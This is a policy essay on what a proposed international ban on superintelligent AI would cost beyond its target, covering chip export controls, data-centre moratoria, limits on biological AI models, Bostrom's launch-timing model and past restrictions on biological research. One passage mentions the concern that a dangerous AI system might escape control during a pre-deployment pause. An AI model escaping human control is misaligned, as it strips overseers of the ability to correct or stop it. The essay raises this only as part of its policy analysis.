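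Exporters could use a quicker notification procedure for consumer chips above the limit, but Nvidia instead released the RTX 4090 D for China, with 14,592 processing cores compared with 16,384 in the original. If its score falls in proportion to the number of cores, it is 4,707, just under the limit. Nvidia said the new card was about 5% slower in games, so Chinese gamers lost little. The original card was not entirely harmless, however, as press reports in late 2023 described Chinese workshops rebuilding RTX 4090s for use in AI servers.

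Nvidia also designed a data-centre chip for China, the H20, which scores 2,368, below a lower limit of 2,400. It has fast memory, which helps when running AI models but did not count in the formula. The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts that national-security experts were angry when the administration then let sales resume.

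The controls also affected countries they did not target. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into three tiers and capped sales of advanced chips to the middle tier, which included Poland and Switzerland. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the caps were meant to leave fewer spare chips that could reach China. President Trump's administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

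On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to China if the government received 25% of the proceeds, as the legal news site JD Supra reports. The policy took effect on January 15, 2026, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials now consider applications to export chips to China case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. They still presume that they will refuse more powerful chips. An exporter must show that:

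- American customers will not have to wait longer for the chip;
- the order will not divert factory capacity from American customers;
- shipments to China will not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States;
- an independent American laboratory has tested samples from each shipment;
- the buyer screens anyone who uses the chips remotely.

Roy (2026) noted in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, thought China was rejecting the H200.

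The spillover onto gamers was small because Nvidia could redesign the card within months. Redesigning also let Nvidia keep selling AI chips that served much the same purpose as the restricted ones, which weakened the controls. A worldwide ban would be harder on harmless buyers than the controls on China, which left Americans and Europeans free to buy the original RTX 4090.

### Moratoria on data centres

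A moratorium on building data centres, which the American senator Bernie Sanders has called for, is much cruder than a rule about chips. Such moratoria, including the Texas pause of August 2026, do not distinguish AI from other computing, so they can also delay data centres for email, bank records and online shops. They do little about existing data centres, whose owners can replace old servers with AI chips.

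Treating all data centres alike makes sense if the aim is to protect local electricity and water supplies, since a bank's servers use those too. But it is a poor way to prevent superintelligence, because developers can build elsewhere. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022, mainly because of their use of power and land, and many operators built across the border in Malaysia.

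### Would home computers be next?

In 2026 many people online argued about whether chip rules would spread to home computers. They were responding to Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Under Plan A, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections. Eventually the chips would contain software that let either government stop them.

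Scott Alexander, an American psychiatrist and blogger, defended the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compared its rules to those for addictive medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and pharmacies must also register and accept inspections. A month's supply still costs about $14. He guessed that the rules would raise the price of AI chips by a few percent. They might also move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries for annoying regulation to as high as the 75th by his estimate, or the 95th by a chip expert's.

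The comparison is fair, but it is less reassuring than he suggests. He admits that the drug rules cause missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages. A chip shortage might hurt a laboratory more than a slightly higher price would.

Alexander thinks laptops are safe from restrictions. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful decentralised training run had reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. But the plan allows for controls if consumer hardware production looks likely to double, which Alexander expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. Governments could then limit production through tradable permits, or require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that they cannot train AI.

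Some commenters on the Astral Codex Ten post were alarmed by that. One, who runs old server hardware at home, worried more about powerful workstations than laptops and did not want a computer that controls what its owner can do. This commenter opposed any restriction on hardware that could plausibly run from a normal 120-volt outlet. The MIRI draft meets that condition today, because an American outlet can continuously supply about 1,440 watts, enough for two H100s at 700 watts each, while 16 of them need 11,200 watts.

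A limit of 16 H100-equivalents might start to affect enthusiasts by 2035. Alexander says the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. At that rate, what cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $14,000 in 2035. The draft's ban on better AI chips would slow the fall in prices, but only by keeping computing expensive for everyone. If training methods continued to improve, governments would also want to lower the limit.

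Sceptics and defenders also disagreed about whether regulators can tell AI chips from other chips. Sceptics pointed out that AI and computer graphics both consist largely of linear algebra, so nobody can build a chip that does one but not the other. Defenders replied that AI chips are already so specialised that regulators can identify them from their published specifications, and that the law often draws arbitrary lines. The defenders are right about today's best AI chips, but the distinction is less clear for the best gaming cards, as the RTX 4090 shows.

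One sceptic predicted that manufacturers would design chips to fall just outside any limit, and that officials would then widen the rules until they covered practically every computer. Nvidia designed the A800, the H20 and the RTX 4090 D to fall just outside US export limits. The government widened its rule once, in 2023, but by 2026 it had quadrupled the performance limit for chips it would consider letting companies export. Wider rules are therefore not inevitable, but Trump relaxed them to sell chips, and a government that believed AI might kill everyone would be less willing to do that.

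From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized* argues for controlling hardware on civil-liberties grounds, because restricting software or publication instead would require extensive surveillance of engineers and researchers. People who dislike inspections of chip factories may still prefer them to that surveillance, although the MIRI draft includes both.

### Slowing chip progress itself

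In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the essayist Gwern Branwen considered a much broader measure, slowing progress in computer chips. Moore's law is the long trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Gwern focused mainly on whole brain emulation, the idea of running a copy of a human brain on a computer, which some people consider dangerous. Emulation would need enormous computing power, so slower progress in chips would delay it.

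Gwern described two ways to stop the fall in chip prices. If all research ended, manufacturers could get a little more out of existing methods, and then prices would level off. If research continued but the factories disappeared, engineers could make new designs only by hand, in small, expensive batches.

He thought governments could do either because the industry is so concentrated. Twenty companies could make the older 130-nanometre chips, but only five could make 22- and 20-nanometre ones. A new factory cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. By 2015 TSMC was planning one for over $26 billion, roughly the cost of the Manhattan Project in 2012 dollars.

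Gwern argued that regulation would slow progress even if chipmakers responded by scattering into small workshops, because large factories make chips far more cheaply and scattering production would raise prices.

He didn't argue for doing this. Slowing chip progress would keep processing power expensive, which would hurt poor countries and makers of cheap devices. "Poverty kills," he wrote, and he said he could not make the solid case that such a policy would require. His reasoning also only partly supports a ban on AI, because he expected slower hardware to make AI based on clever algorithms more likely to arrive before brain emulation. Modern AI also needs a great deal of hardware, so slower chips would probably delay it too, while hurting everyone who uses a computer.

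### Monitoring, capping or closing factories

Monitoring is enough to prevent large training runs while letting people keep using existing AI, if inspectors can stay. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, which defends the plan, estimates that a secret project under monitoring would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal. Smuggling makes any such estimate uncertain. Epoch AI cites an American indictment over the diversion of $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips.

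Monitoring does much less against a government that openly expels the inspectors. With 100,000 H100s, such a government could complete a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOPs, a thousand times the draft's limit, in about 117 days, so other countries would have less than four months to stop it.

A cap on chip output keeps that period from getting much shorter, because it stops countries from accumulating ever more chips. It also makes chips scarce. CNAS already fears that rising chip costs will price out researchers and scientists, and a cap could make this worse. But AI companies might buy fewer chips if they were no longer allowed to train larger models, which would leave more for everyone else.

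Closing factories suits people who distrust inspections or want a much longer warning. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled both the supply chain and the existing chips, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against dismantling both because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and think monitoring can work.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, prefers closing the key factories in the AI compute supply chain. In *Systematically Dismantle the AI Compute Supply Chain* (2026), he argues that governments could do this easily enough, since the factories are in the United States and allied countries. He thinks consumers would mainly give up AI itself.

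Whether he is right depends on which factories close. Closing TSMC's advanced fabs would also cost the world most of its new high-end phones and laptops. Governments could instead close the plants that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and those that package AI chips, since ordinary computers can mostly do without both. Some AI chips could still be made, because the American company Cerebras has a design that does not need HBM. Krueger accepts that governments might have to include older technology to cover enough of the world's computing power, and that this becomes harder the further back they go.

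Chips that people already own would keep working for years after the factories closed. *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if dangerous AI is close, controlling production comes too late, though its author later conceded that export controls probably would matter. The argument is a good objection to closing factories while leaving existing data centres alone, but it does not apply to the sixteen-chip rule, which covers old chips as well as new ones.

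## How a ban on AI reaches medicine and genetics

The sixteen-chip rule and the limits on training would apply to hospitals and biology laboratories as well as AI companies. Governments might also restrict brain research or genetics if these fields seemed likely to produce a superhuman mind by another route. Patients would wait longer for any treatments that better AI would have helped to find.

### Biological models above the limit

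Biologists train AI models on proteins, DNA and images of cells much as other developers train them on text. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, which helps chemists design drugs that fit it. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute, is trained to predict the next letter in a stretch of DNA, so it can also generate new DNA sequences.

The usual estimate of training compute, 6 × N × D, also works for DNA models, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of DNA letters in the training data. *C3P* (2026), a paper on how bacteria control their genes, applies it to several such models. According to BioAtlas' *Genome-scale generative biology* (2026), the largest Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and was trained on more than nine trillion letters. By this estimate, its training took about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs, roughly twice the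 MIRI draft's limit.

EDEN, a family of DNA models from the British company Basecamp Research, is similar in size. The company said in January 2026 that training the largest model took 1.95 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs on 1,008 Nvidia chips. *Scaling Laws and Architectural Frontiers in Metagenomic Foundation Models* reports that this model has 28 billion parameters and was trained on 9.7 trillion letters of DNA, for which the formula gives a slightly lower figure of 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs. The company called the model comparable in scale to GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about ten times as much compute to train.

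Models of cell images and brain scans took far less compute to train. *Simplifying, Scaling, and Saturating Flow Matching for Cell Microscopy* (2026) puts the microscopy model CellFlux at about 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOPs, and *A Scaling Study for fMRI Foundation Models* (2026) puts the brain-scan model BrainLM at about 2 × 10<sup>20</sup>. The AlphaFold figures below are rough estimates based on how many chips its developers used and for how many days. The ESM3 figure comes from its developer.

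| Model | Data | Training FLOPs | Under the MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| CellFlux | Microscope images | 8 × 10<sup>18</sup> | No permission needed |
| BrainLM-111M | Brain scans | 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | No permission needed |
| AlphaFold 2 (2021) | Proteins | 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> | No permission needed |
| AlphaFold 3 (2024) | Proteins, DNA, drug molecules | 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Needs approval |
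| Evo 2, smaller version (2025) | DNA | 9 × 10<sup>22</sup> | Needs approval |
| xTrimoPGLM (2023) | Proteins | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Needs approval |
| ESM3, largest version (2024) | Proteins | 1.07 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |
| EDEN, largest version (2026) | DNA | 1.95 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |
| Evo 2, largest version (2025) | DNA | 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |

Three of these models exceed the limit, ESM3 by only 7%. Most biological models are far below it. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, most of them with between tens of millions and a few billion parameters. It also finds that biologists lack good data more than they lack computing power. If so, a cap on training would hinder biology less than it would hinder chatbot developers.

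The cap would matter more over time. Epoch AI found that the computation used for leading protein language models, such as ESM3, was growing 3.7-fold a year. For specialised models such as AlphaFold, the estimate was 2.2-fold, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.1 to 7.4. At 2.2-fold growth, a successor to AlphaFold 3 would reach the cap about four years after it. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, describes rapid scaling from 2017 to 2021 and then a marked slowdown.

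Biologists could go on adapting the models they already have. About a fifth of the biology models in Epoch AI's database are adaptations of an earlier model, most often the protein model ESM-2. A laboratory could train the largest Evo 2 model on another 42 billion letters of DNA, the length of about 13 human genomes, before it needed approval. It could not train on more than ten times that amount, because the draft limits further training of old models. These rules would easily allow a study of one bacterium or one gene family, but they would rule out training the model on the half a million complete genomes in UK Biobank, a British research collection.

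### Laboratory computers and patient records

A laboratory that trains no large AI models can still own a computing cluster covered by a ban. Structural biologists use graphics processors to turn electron-microscope images into three-dimensional structures, chemists use them to simulate how a drug moves inside a protein, and some DNA sequencers need them to convert electrical signals into the letters of a DNA sequence.

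Older equipment reaches the draft's memory limit first. Three servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each, a common purchase a few years ago, have less than half the computing power of 16 H100s. But at 80 gigabytes per chip, they have 1,920 gigabytes of memory, well above the limit of 1,280. A laboratory that keeps all three in the same building would have to declare them and accept inspectors.

Scher and colleagues do not consider it very burdensome for a laboratory to use its chips remotely in a larger data centre. They are probably right about drug simulations, since many companies already rent their computing. Remote use is more awkward for an electron microscope that produces terabytes of images a day, because the laboratory has to send them all to the data centre.

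Hospitals would have to show the coalition's staff their training data before any run that needs approval. Scher and colleagues expect this data to include personal health information. They propose supervising and logging access, banning copying, and forbidding inspectors to carry storage devices out of the building. Chinese officials would still be present where an American hospital keeps its patients' records. Since April 2025, American rules have restricted Chinese access to genetic data on as few as 100 Americans, so the United States would have to make an exception to those rules. Some hospitals would probably keep their models below the approval threshold to avoid inspection.

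### The medical exceptions

The draft leaves applied research such as drug discovery legal, and Article IV lets the technical body authorise exceptions to the training limits for medical technology that its director considers safe. With an exception, a developer could train a model above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs under supervision, or expect approval for a run between the two thresholds.

Under Article IV, the technical body "may" grant an exception for a successor to Evo 2, but it doesn't have to, and it has no deadline for deciding. The United States and China can each veto an exception. A Chinese drug company might wait for approval from a US government that wants American companies to reach the same result first, and an American company is just as likely to face this problem with China. The draft would be better for medicine if it listed in advance the types of model that qualify.

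Such a list has to separate narrow models from general ones. Yudkowsky offered a rule for this in a March 2023 essay for Time magazine that called for a worldwide halt to large training runs. He said he might exempt AI trained solely on problems in biology and biotechnology, without text from the internet, and "not to the level where they start talking or planning". He would drop the exception if it complicated matters at all. He and Soares were more open to medical AI in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, published two years later.

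EDEN and Evo 2 appear to pass his test. The Decoder's *UK startup turns planetary biodiversity into AI generated drug candidates* reports that EDEN's initial training used only the DNA of organisms the company had collected around the world, with no human, laboratory or clinical data. An inspector could check this by looking at the training files. The rule also has a sensible rationale, since a model trained only on DNA has had little chance to learn about software, money or persuasion.

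Many medical systems fail the test because they need language. MedGemma, a family of models that Google released in 2025, can answer questions about X-rays and patients' notes. Google built it from Gemma 3, a general model whose largest version took about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOPs to train. Under the draft, doctors could keep using MedGemma, and developers could adapt it with a good deal more medical text. But nobody could train a better general model to build a medical one from. An exception for the medical training would not help, because almost all the computation goes into the general training.

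Developers can also connect a narrow model to a general one after both have been trained. Basecamp Research (2026) announced in July that scientists could use EDEN through Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose assistant, to design antibiotics and rank vaccine targets in conversation. Connecting them does not require training a new model, so the training limits would not apply. An inspector who had approved EDEN as a narrow model would then find a general model, which can talk and plan, directing its work.

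Research on methods is harder still to classify. Basecamp's researchers compared three designs for DNA models and found that one based on Meta's Llama, a family of chatbots, made the best use of additional computation. Evo 2's developers invented a different design, which they say trains up to three times as fast as a transformer on very long sequences. Both projects were about biology, but a chatbot developer could learn from either. Article VIII permits application research only if it does not advance general abilities, so Evo 2's developers could not have been sure that their work was legal under it.

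A narrow biological model may also be dangerous. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Such viruses might one day cure antibiotic-resistant infections, but using the same skill to design viruses that infect people would be alarming. BioAtlas rightly cautions that a plausible sequence may not produce a viable organism, and the researchers had to make and test hundreds of designs to find the 16 that worked.

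The developers of Evo 2 and of an open version of ESM3 left viruses that infect humans out of the training data. Someone who downloads such a model can partly undo this by training it on the missing sequences. Epoch AI found documented safeguards for only 1.4% of biological models, excluding general-purpose chatbots.

Governments have sometimes been stricter with biological AI than with other kinds. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* explains that Biden's executive order required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. The MIRI draft would relax the rules for the same models. Each approach makes sense for its purpose, since the draft is meant to prevent superintelligence and the order also addressed biological weapons. A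 government worried about both could not exempt a model just because it has a medical use.

### Brains, cultured neurons and genes

The draft forbids superintelligence "by any means", so it matters whether biologists could produce something similar without training a large model.

One possible route is whole brain emulation, which would begin with a map of a brain's connections. In October 2024 a large collaboration published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain containing roughly 500 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a map alone would not show how each neuron behaves, so human brain emulation looks distant.

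The draft lists connectomics, the mapping of the brain's connections, among the fields that the coalition might restrict later. (It also lists "fast genetic algorithms", but these are computer programs that imitate natural selection and don't involve actual genes.) Restricting connectomics now would sacrifice research on epilepsy and other brain diseases to delay something that may be decades away. Brain mapping also depends on AI, because people could never trace all the nerve fibres by hand. A ban that held back image-recognition methods would therefore slow brain mapping even if the coalition never restricted connectomics itself.

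The draft's training limits would do little to restrict emulation itself, because they are based on the number of operations used to adjust a model's parameters, and the builder of an emulation would copy many of those parameters from a scan. The chip rules would be more effective. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that running a brain in real time as a simple network of firing neurons would take about 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, the full output of around a thousand H100 chips. A more detailed simulation might need ten million chips. Under the chip rules, either simulation would have to run in a declared facility.

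Researchers can also compute with living neurons. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs and its partners reported that about 800,000 neurons in a dish had learned to play a crude version of the video game Pong. In 2025 the company began selling a computer containing human neurons for about $35,000. These cultures contain no AI chips and perform no FLOPs in the usual sense, so the draft's numerical limits do not apply to them. The draft's list of other approaches also omits them, but the Research Controls division could add them.

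There is no strong reason yet to extend a ban on AI to human neurons grown in a dish and connected to a computer. One such dish had about a hundred-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain. Laboratories also grow human neurons to study Alzheimer's disease and test drugs, and in April 2025 the U.S. Food and Drug Administration said it wanted drug companies to use more such tissue in place of animals. A rule against growing neurons would affect all of this work. A rule against connecting them to a computer would be narrower, but scientists also do that to see how a drug affects the neurons.

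The draft does not cover genetic enhancement of human intelligence, because it defines AI as a computational system. Yudkowsky and Soares would like to see more such enhancement, and the prospect of smarter people is part of their reason for wanting to halt AI for a while. Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they have suggested creating a team of genetically engineered "supergeniuses" to guide humanity through the eventual transition to superintelligence.

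That would have to be a long while. Suppose parents choose among ten embryos according to a genetic score for intelligence. The expected gain in IQ points over a random choice is about

1.54 × 15 × √(*v* / 2),

where 1.54 is how far the best of ten usually lies above the average in standard deviations, 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and *v* is the share of the differences between people that the score explains. The division by two reflects the fact that siblings differ less than strangers. A score that explains 5% gives a gain of under four points. A perfect genetic score, if genes of this kind account for half the differences, gives about 11.5. Editing many genes at once might achieve more, but nobody has shown how to do it safely. In either case the children would need some 25 years to grow up and learn the field, so the halt would have to last a generation.

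Others want limits on genetics too, and Hoel is the clearest example among those who would ban AI. In May 2025, three organisations of gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year moratorium on editing genes that children would inherit. They did not propose to ban AI, and they wanted to keep treating patients with edits that would not be inherited. There is therefore no agreed programme to restrict both AI and genetics. A government could restrict one without the other, as some of the strongest opponents of superintelligence would want.

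### What AI has contributed to new drugs

How much a ban on AI would harm medicine depends on how much AI helps, and there is now some evidence from patients. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target protein and design rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a trial published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo breathed out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups and was mainly designed to test safety.

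Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is further along in development. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations, with some machine learning. In December 2025 the Japanese company Takeda announced that the drug had succeeded in two large trials. Other results have been disappointing. In May 2025 the American company Recursion abandoned its leading drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels because longer follow-up did not confirm the early signs of benefit.

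The results are more impressive in research that has not yet reached patients. In August 2025, researchers at MIT reported using AI to design two new antibiotics, which worked in mice against gonorrhoea and the drug-resistant bacterium MRSA. Anthropic's *EDEN by Basecamp Research*, a product page, claims that 97% of the antibacterial peptides EDEN designed were active in the laboratory. That rate would be remarkable, but it is a seller's figure, and many substances that kill bacteria in a dish are toxic or break down too quickly in the body.

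None of these drugs came from a model the size of a leading chatbot. Insilico and the MIT group used specialised models, and the simulations behind zasocitinib needed computers but no frontier AI. A ban with working exceptions would allow most of this work to continue. The evidence that general models help find drugs is newer and weaker. In 2025, Google reported that its AI co-scientist, a system built on Gemini, had proposed existing drugs as leukaemia treatments that killed cancer cells in laboratory tests. A ban on larger general models would put future gains of that kind at risk.

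AI has also shortened only part of the process so far. Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to choosing a drug. Tests in people had then run for more than three years when the 2025 results appeared, and larger trials were still to come. A somewhat better model would save little of that time, because doctors have to wait to see what happens to patients. People who expect enormous medical benefits from AI are usually thinking of superintelligence.

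### The price of waiting

Bostrom's 2026 paper calculates what those benefits might be worth to people alive today. Its simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without superintelligence, people have about 40 more years to live on average. If the launch succeeds, new medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of 1 / 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching increases life expectancy if

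(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

so for any *x* below about 97%.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, Bostrom finds, it would fall to 33%. If a successful launch had a 10% chance of bringing the full 1,400 years and otherwise left lifespans unchanged, the acceptable risk would be 77%. With a 1% chance, it would be 25%. Slow clinical trials matter less, since the acceptable risk would still be about 96% if the treatments took ten years to arrive after the launch.

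The more useful version of the model asks how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk *P* falls by a fixed proportion each year, at a continuous rate *k*. Waiting another year gives people a year of ordinary life and reduces the risk, which together are worth 1 + 1,400*kP* years of life. But about one person in 40 dies during that year and misses the benefits, which costs 35(1 − *P*). The two are equal when

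*P* = 34 / (35 + 1,400*k*),

and that is the best moment to launch. The waiting times below are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column follows from the formula.

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% | Launch when risk falls to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Now | Now | Now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years | 69% |
| 10% | Now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
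| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3.4% |

The last column shows the risk at which people should launch, according to the model. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, they should launch while there is still a 19% chance that everyone will die. If it removes only a hundredth each year, they should launch at 69%, because too many people would die of old age while waiting for the risk to fall further.

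With a 50% initial risk and 10% annual safety progress, Bostrom calculates a wait of 9.4 years. The wait rises to 11.3 years if each future year is valued 3% less than the one before, and falls to 6.7 if life after superintelligence is also twice as good. It rises to 8.4 if people also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. These changes matter less than the initial risk and the speed of safety research, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

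The most important objection is that extinction would prevent all future generations, whereas a delay mostly harms people now alive. Bostrom made this argument in 2003, when he calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. His 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deliberately leaves future generations out. On the forum LessWrong, a critic feared that people would quote the paper's result as a general case for speed, although it sets aside nearly every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this narrow view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more complicated one.

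Some people also reject the case for speed out of self-interest. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the push for faster AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. The average also leaves out a conflict between ages, since a dying patient has much more reason to hurry than a healthy student. Existing people want more than long lives for themselves, and many would refuse several extra centuries of life if it meant a large risk to their children.

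Even on Bostrom's narrow terms, opponents of AI could defend a long halt if they are right about the danger. Someone who puts the initial risk at 99% and expects safety research to remove 1% of it a year should wait 35 years. Bostrom disagrees more sharply with Scher and colleagues at MIRI about when to stop. Under many of his assumptions, developers should move quickly until they can build such a system, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. The MIRI researchers want to stop before anyone trains it, because a dangerous system might escape control during that pause and because inspectors would have to police its use as well as its training.

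The medical exceptions also weaken the medical argument for ending a halt early, and they weaken it more the more freely biologists can work. Suppose that ordinary medicine, helped by narrow AI, doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 to 80 years. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's basic model would then increase from about nine years to fifteen.

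## What limits on biological research stopped besides their target

Nobody can count the drugs that a future ban on AI would delay, but governments have restricted several kinds of biological research, and in a few cases economists and scientists have estimated how much research this held back. The best of these studies judge what would have happened without the restriction by using a comparison group of similar research that it did not cover.

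### Embryonic stem cells, 2001 to 2009

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. Research on them is controversial because biologists obtain them by destroying an embryo that is a few days old (Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research*, 2012). In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on stem-cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) that already existed, because he did not want taxpayers' money to encourage the destruction of more embryos. Scientists could still study newer lines with private or state money, but scientists with federal grants had to do so in a separate laboratory.

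Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the effect from citations. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the papers that cited them each year until 2007, separating American work from foreign work. Their comparison group was RNA interference, a way of switching off genes that also took off in 1998 and that the policy did not affect. In simplified form, they looked at what happened after 2000 to the ratio

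(US papers / foreign papers on stem cells) ÷ (US papers / foreign papers on RNA interference).

The full calculation also adjusts for the age of each cited paper and how often scientists usually cite it. By this measure, American stem-cell work was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. For 2007 by itself, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

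The policy can hardly explain the decline in 2001, because Bush announced it in August and a project usually takes at least six months to appear in print. Furman and colleagues point to the uncertainty after the 2000 election, when the new administration put stem-cell grant applications on hold. American scientists apparently did almost as badly while waiting for the policy as they did under it.

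The recovery depended on money and connections. Output at the 25 leading American universities fell by about a third on average and then returned nearly to normal, while at other American institutions it fell by 46% and recovered only partly. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. The number of papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped only in 2001. But Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist, in *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, that he was limiting his effort in the field because it took time and resources away from other things.

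A count of citations cannot show how much of the lost work was spillover, because it mixes research on new lines, which Bush meant to stop funding, with research on the approved lines, which he meant to continue. It also misses research that did not build on the 16 papers. When Furman and colleagues used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison group instead, human embryonic work did clearly worse only in 2002 and 2003. Perhaps the policy discouraged Americans from working on stem cells in general, but the comparison is a poor test because laboratories often work with several kinds of stem cell and can switch between them.

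The result also depends on what one thinks would have happened without Bush's policy. The Clinton administration had invited applications for embryonic stem-cell grants but never awarded any, so Bush was the first president to fund this research. The Scientist article *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* argued that his policy had increased funding worldwide by provoking state governments, companies and charities to pay for the research. Furman and colleagues' figures for the first few years do not support that claim for the United States.

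The study did not test whether the policy saved any embryos. The policy may have saved few, since donors and states paid for work on new stem cell lines. President Obama lifted the limit in March 2009.

### Anthrax and Ebola after 2001

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail. No law forbade him to have them. Congress responded by regulating the transfer of listed dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents. After anthrax spores mailed to politicians and journalists killed five people in 2001, Congress extended the rules to cover possession. Laboratories that hold these agents must now register, secure their stocks and accept inspections, and the government checks the background of everyone with access.

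Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, compared research on anthrax and Ebola with research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common hospital bacterium that is not a select agent. Morse (2015), in *Pathogen Security*, gives their figures for papers published per million dollars of funding:

| Organism | Before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
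|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (comparison) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that select-agent research had become two to five times as expensive. But research on *Klebsiella*, which the select-agent rules didn't cover, also became more expensive. Relative to *Klebsiella* research, the cost rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

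Even the smaller factors may be due in large part to causes other than the select-agent rules. The government spent far more on research into both pathogens after the anthrax letters, and the number of papers rose. A field that suddenly receives a lot of money has to spend some of it on buildings and new staff before it publishes anything. Morse adds that the price of laboratory animals had gone up, that work in high-containment laboratories is expensive, and that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. He co-chaired the committee that designed the first select-agent rules, so he has reason to defend them, but his objections are sound, since *Klebsiella* researchers do not need monkeys in a maximum-containment laboratory.

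The study also found no sign that a few powerful institutions had taken over the research. American collaboration with foreign scientists on Ebola grew. Foreign collaboration on anthrax shrank, but only in studies that did not use live, virulent bacteria, which the rules should have affected least. Scientists left select-agent research sooner than they left *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that some of them were graduate students who changed fields after their degrees.

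Researchers' own accounts better show how the rules caused harm. In surveys in 2004 and 2005, over a fifth of select-agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had spent research money on security. For *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis* (2018), Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues spoke to people in the field, who said that delays led some scientists to choose unregulated topics and that the cost of security and paperwork had helped persuade some institutions to give up select agents. They spoke to too few people to say how common this was, and found hardly any data on such indirect losses. Still, in another survey, 93% of investigators said these agents should be regulated.

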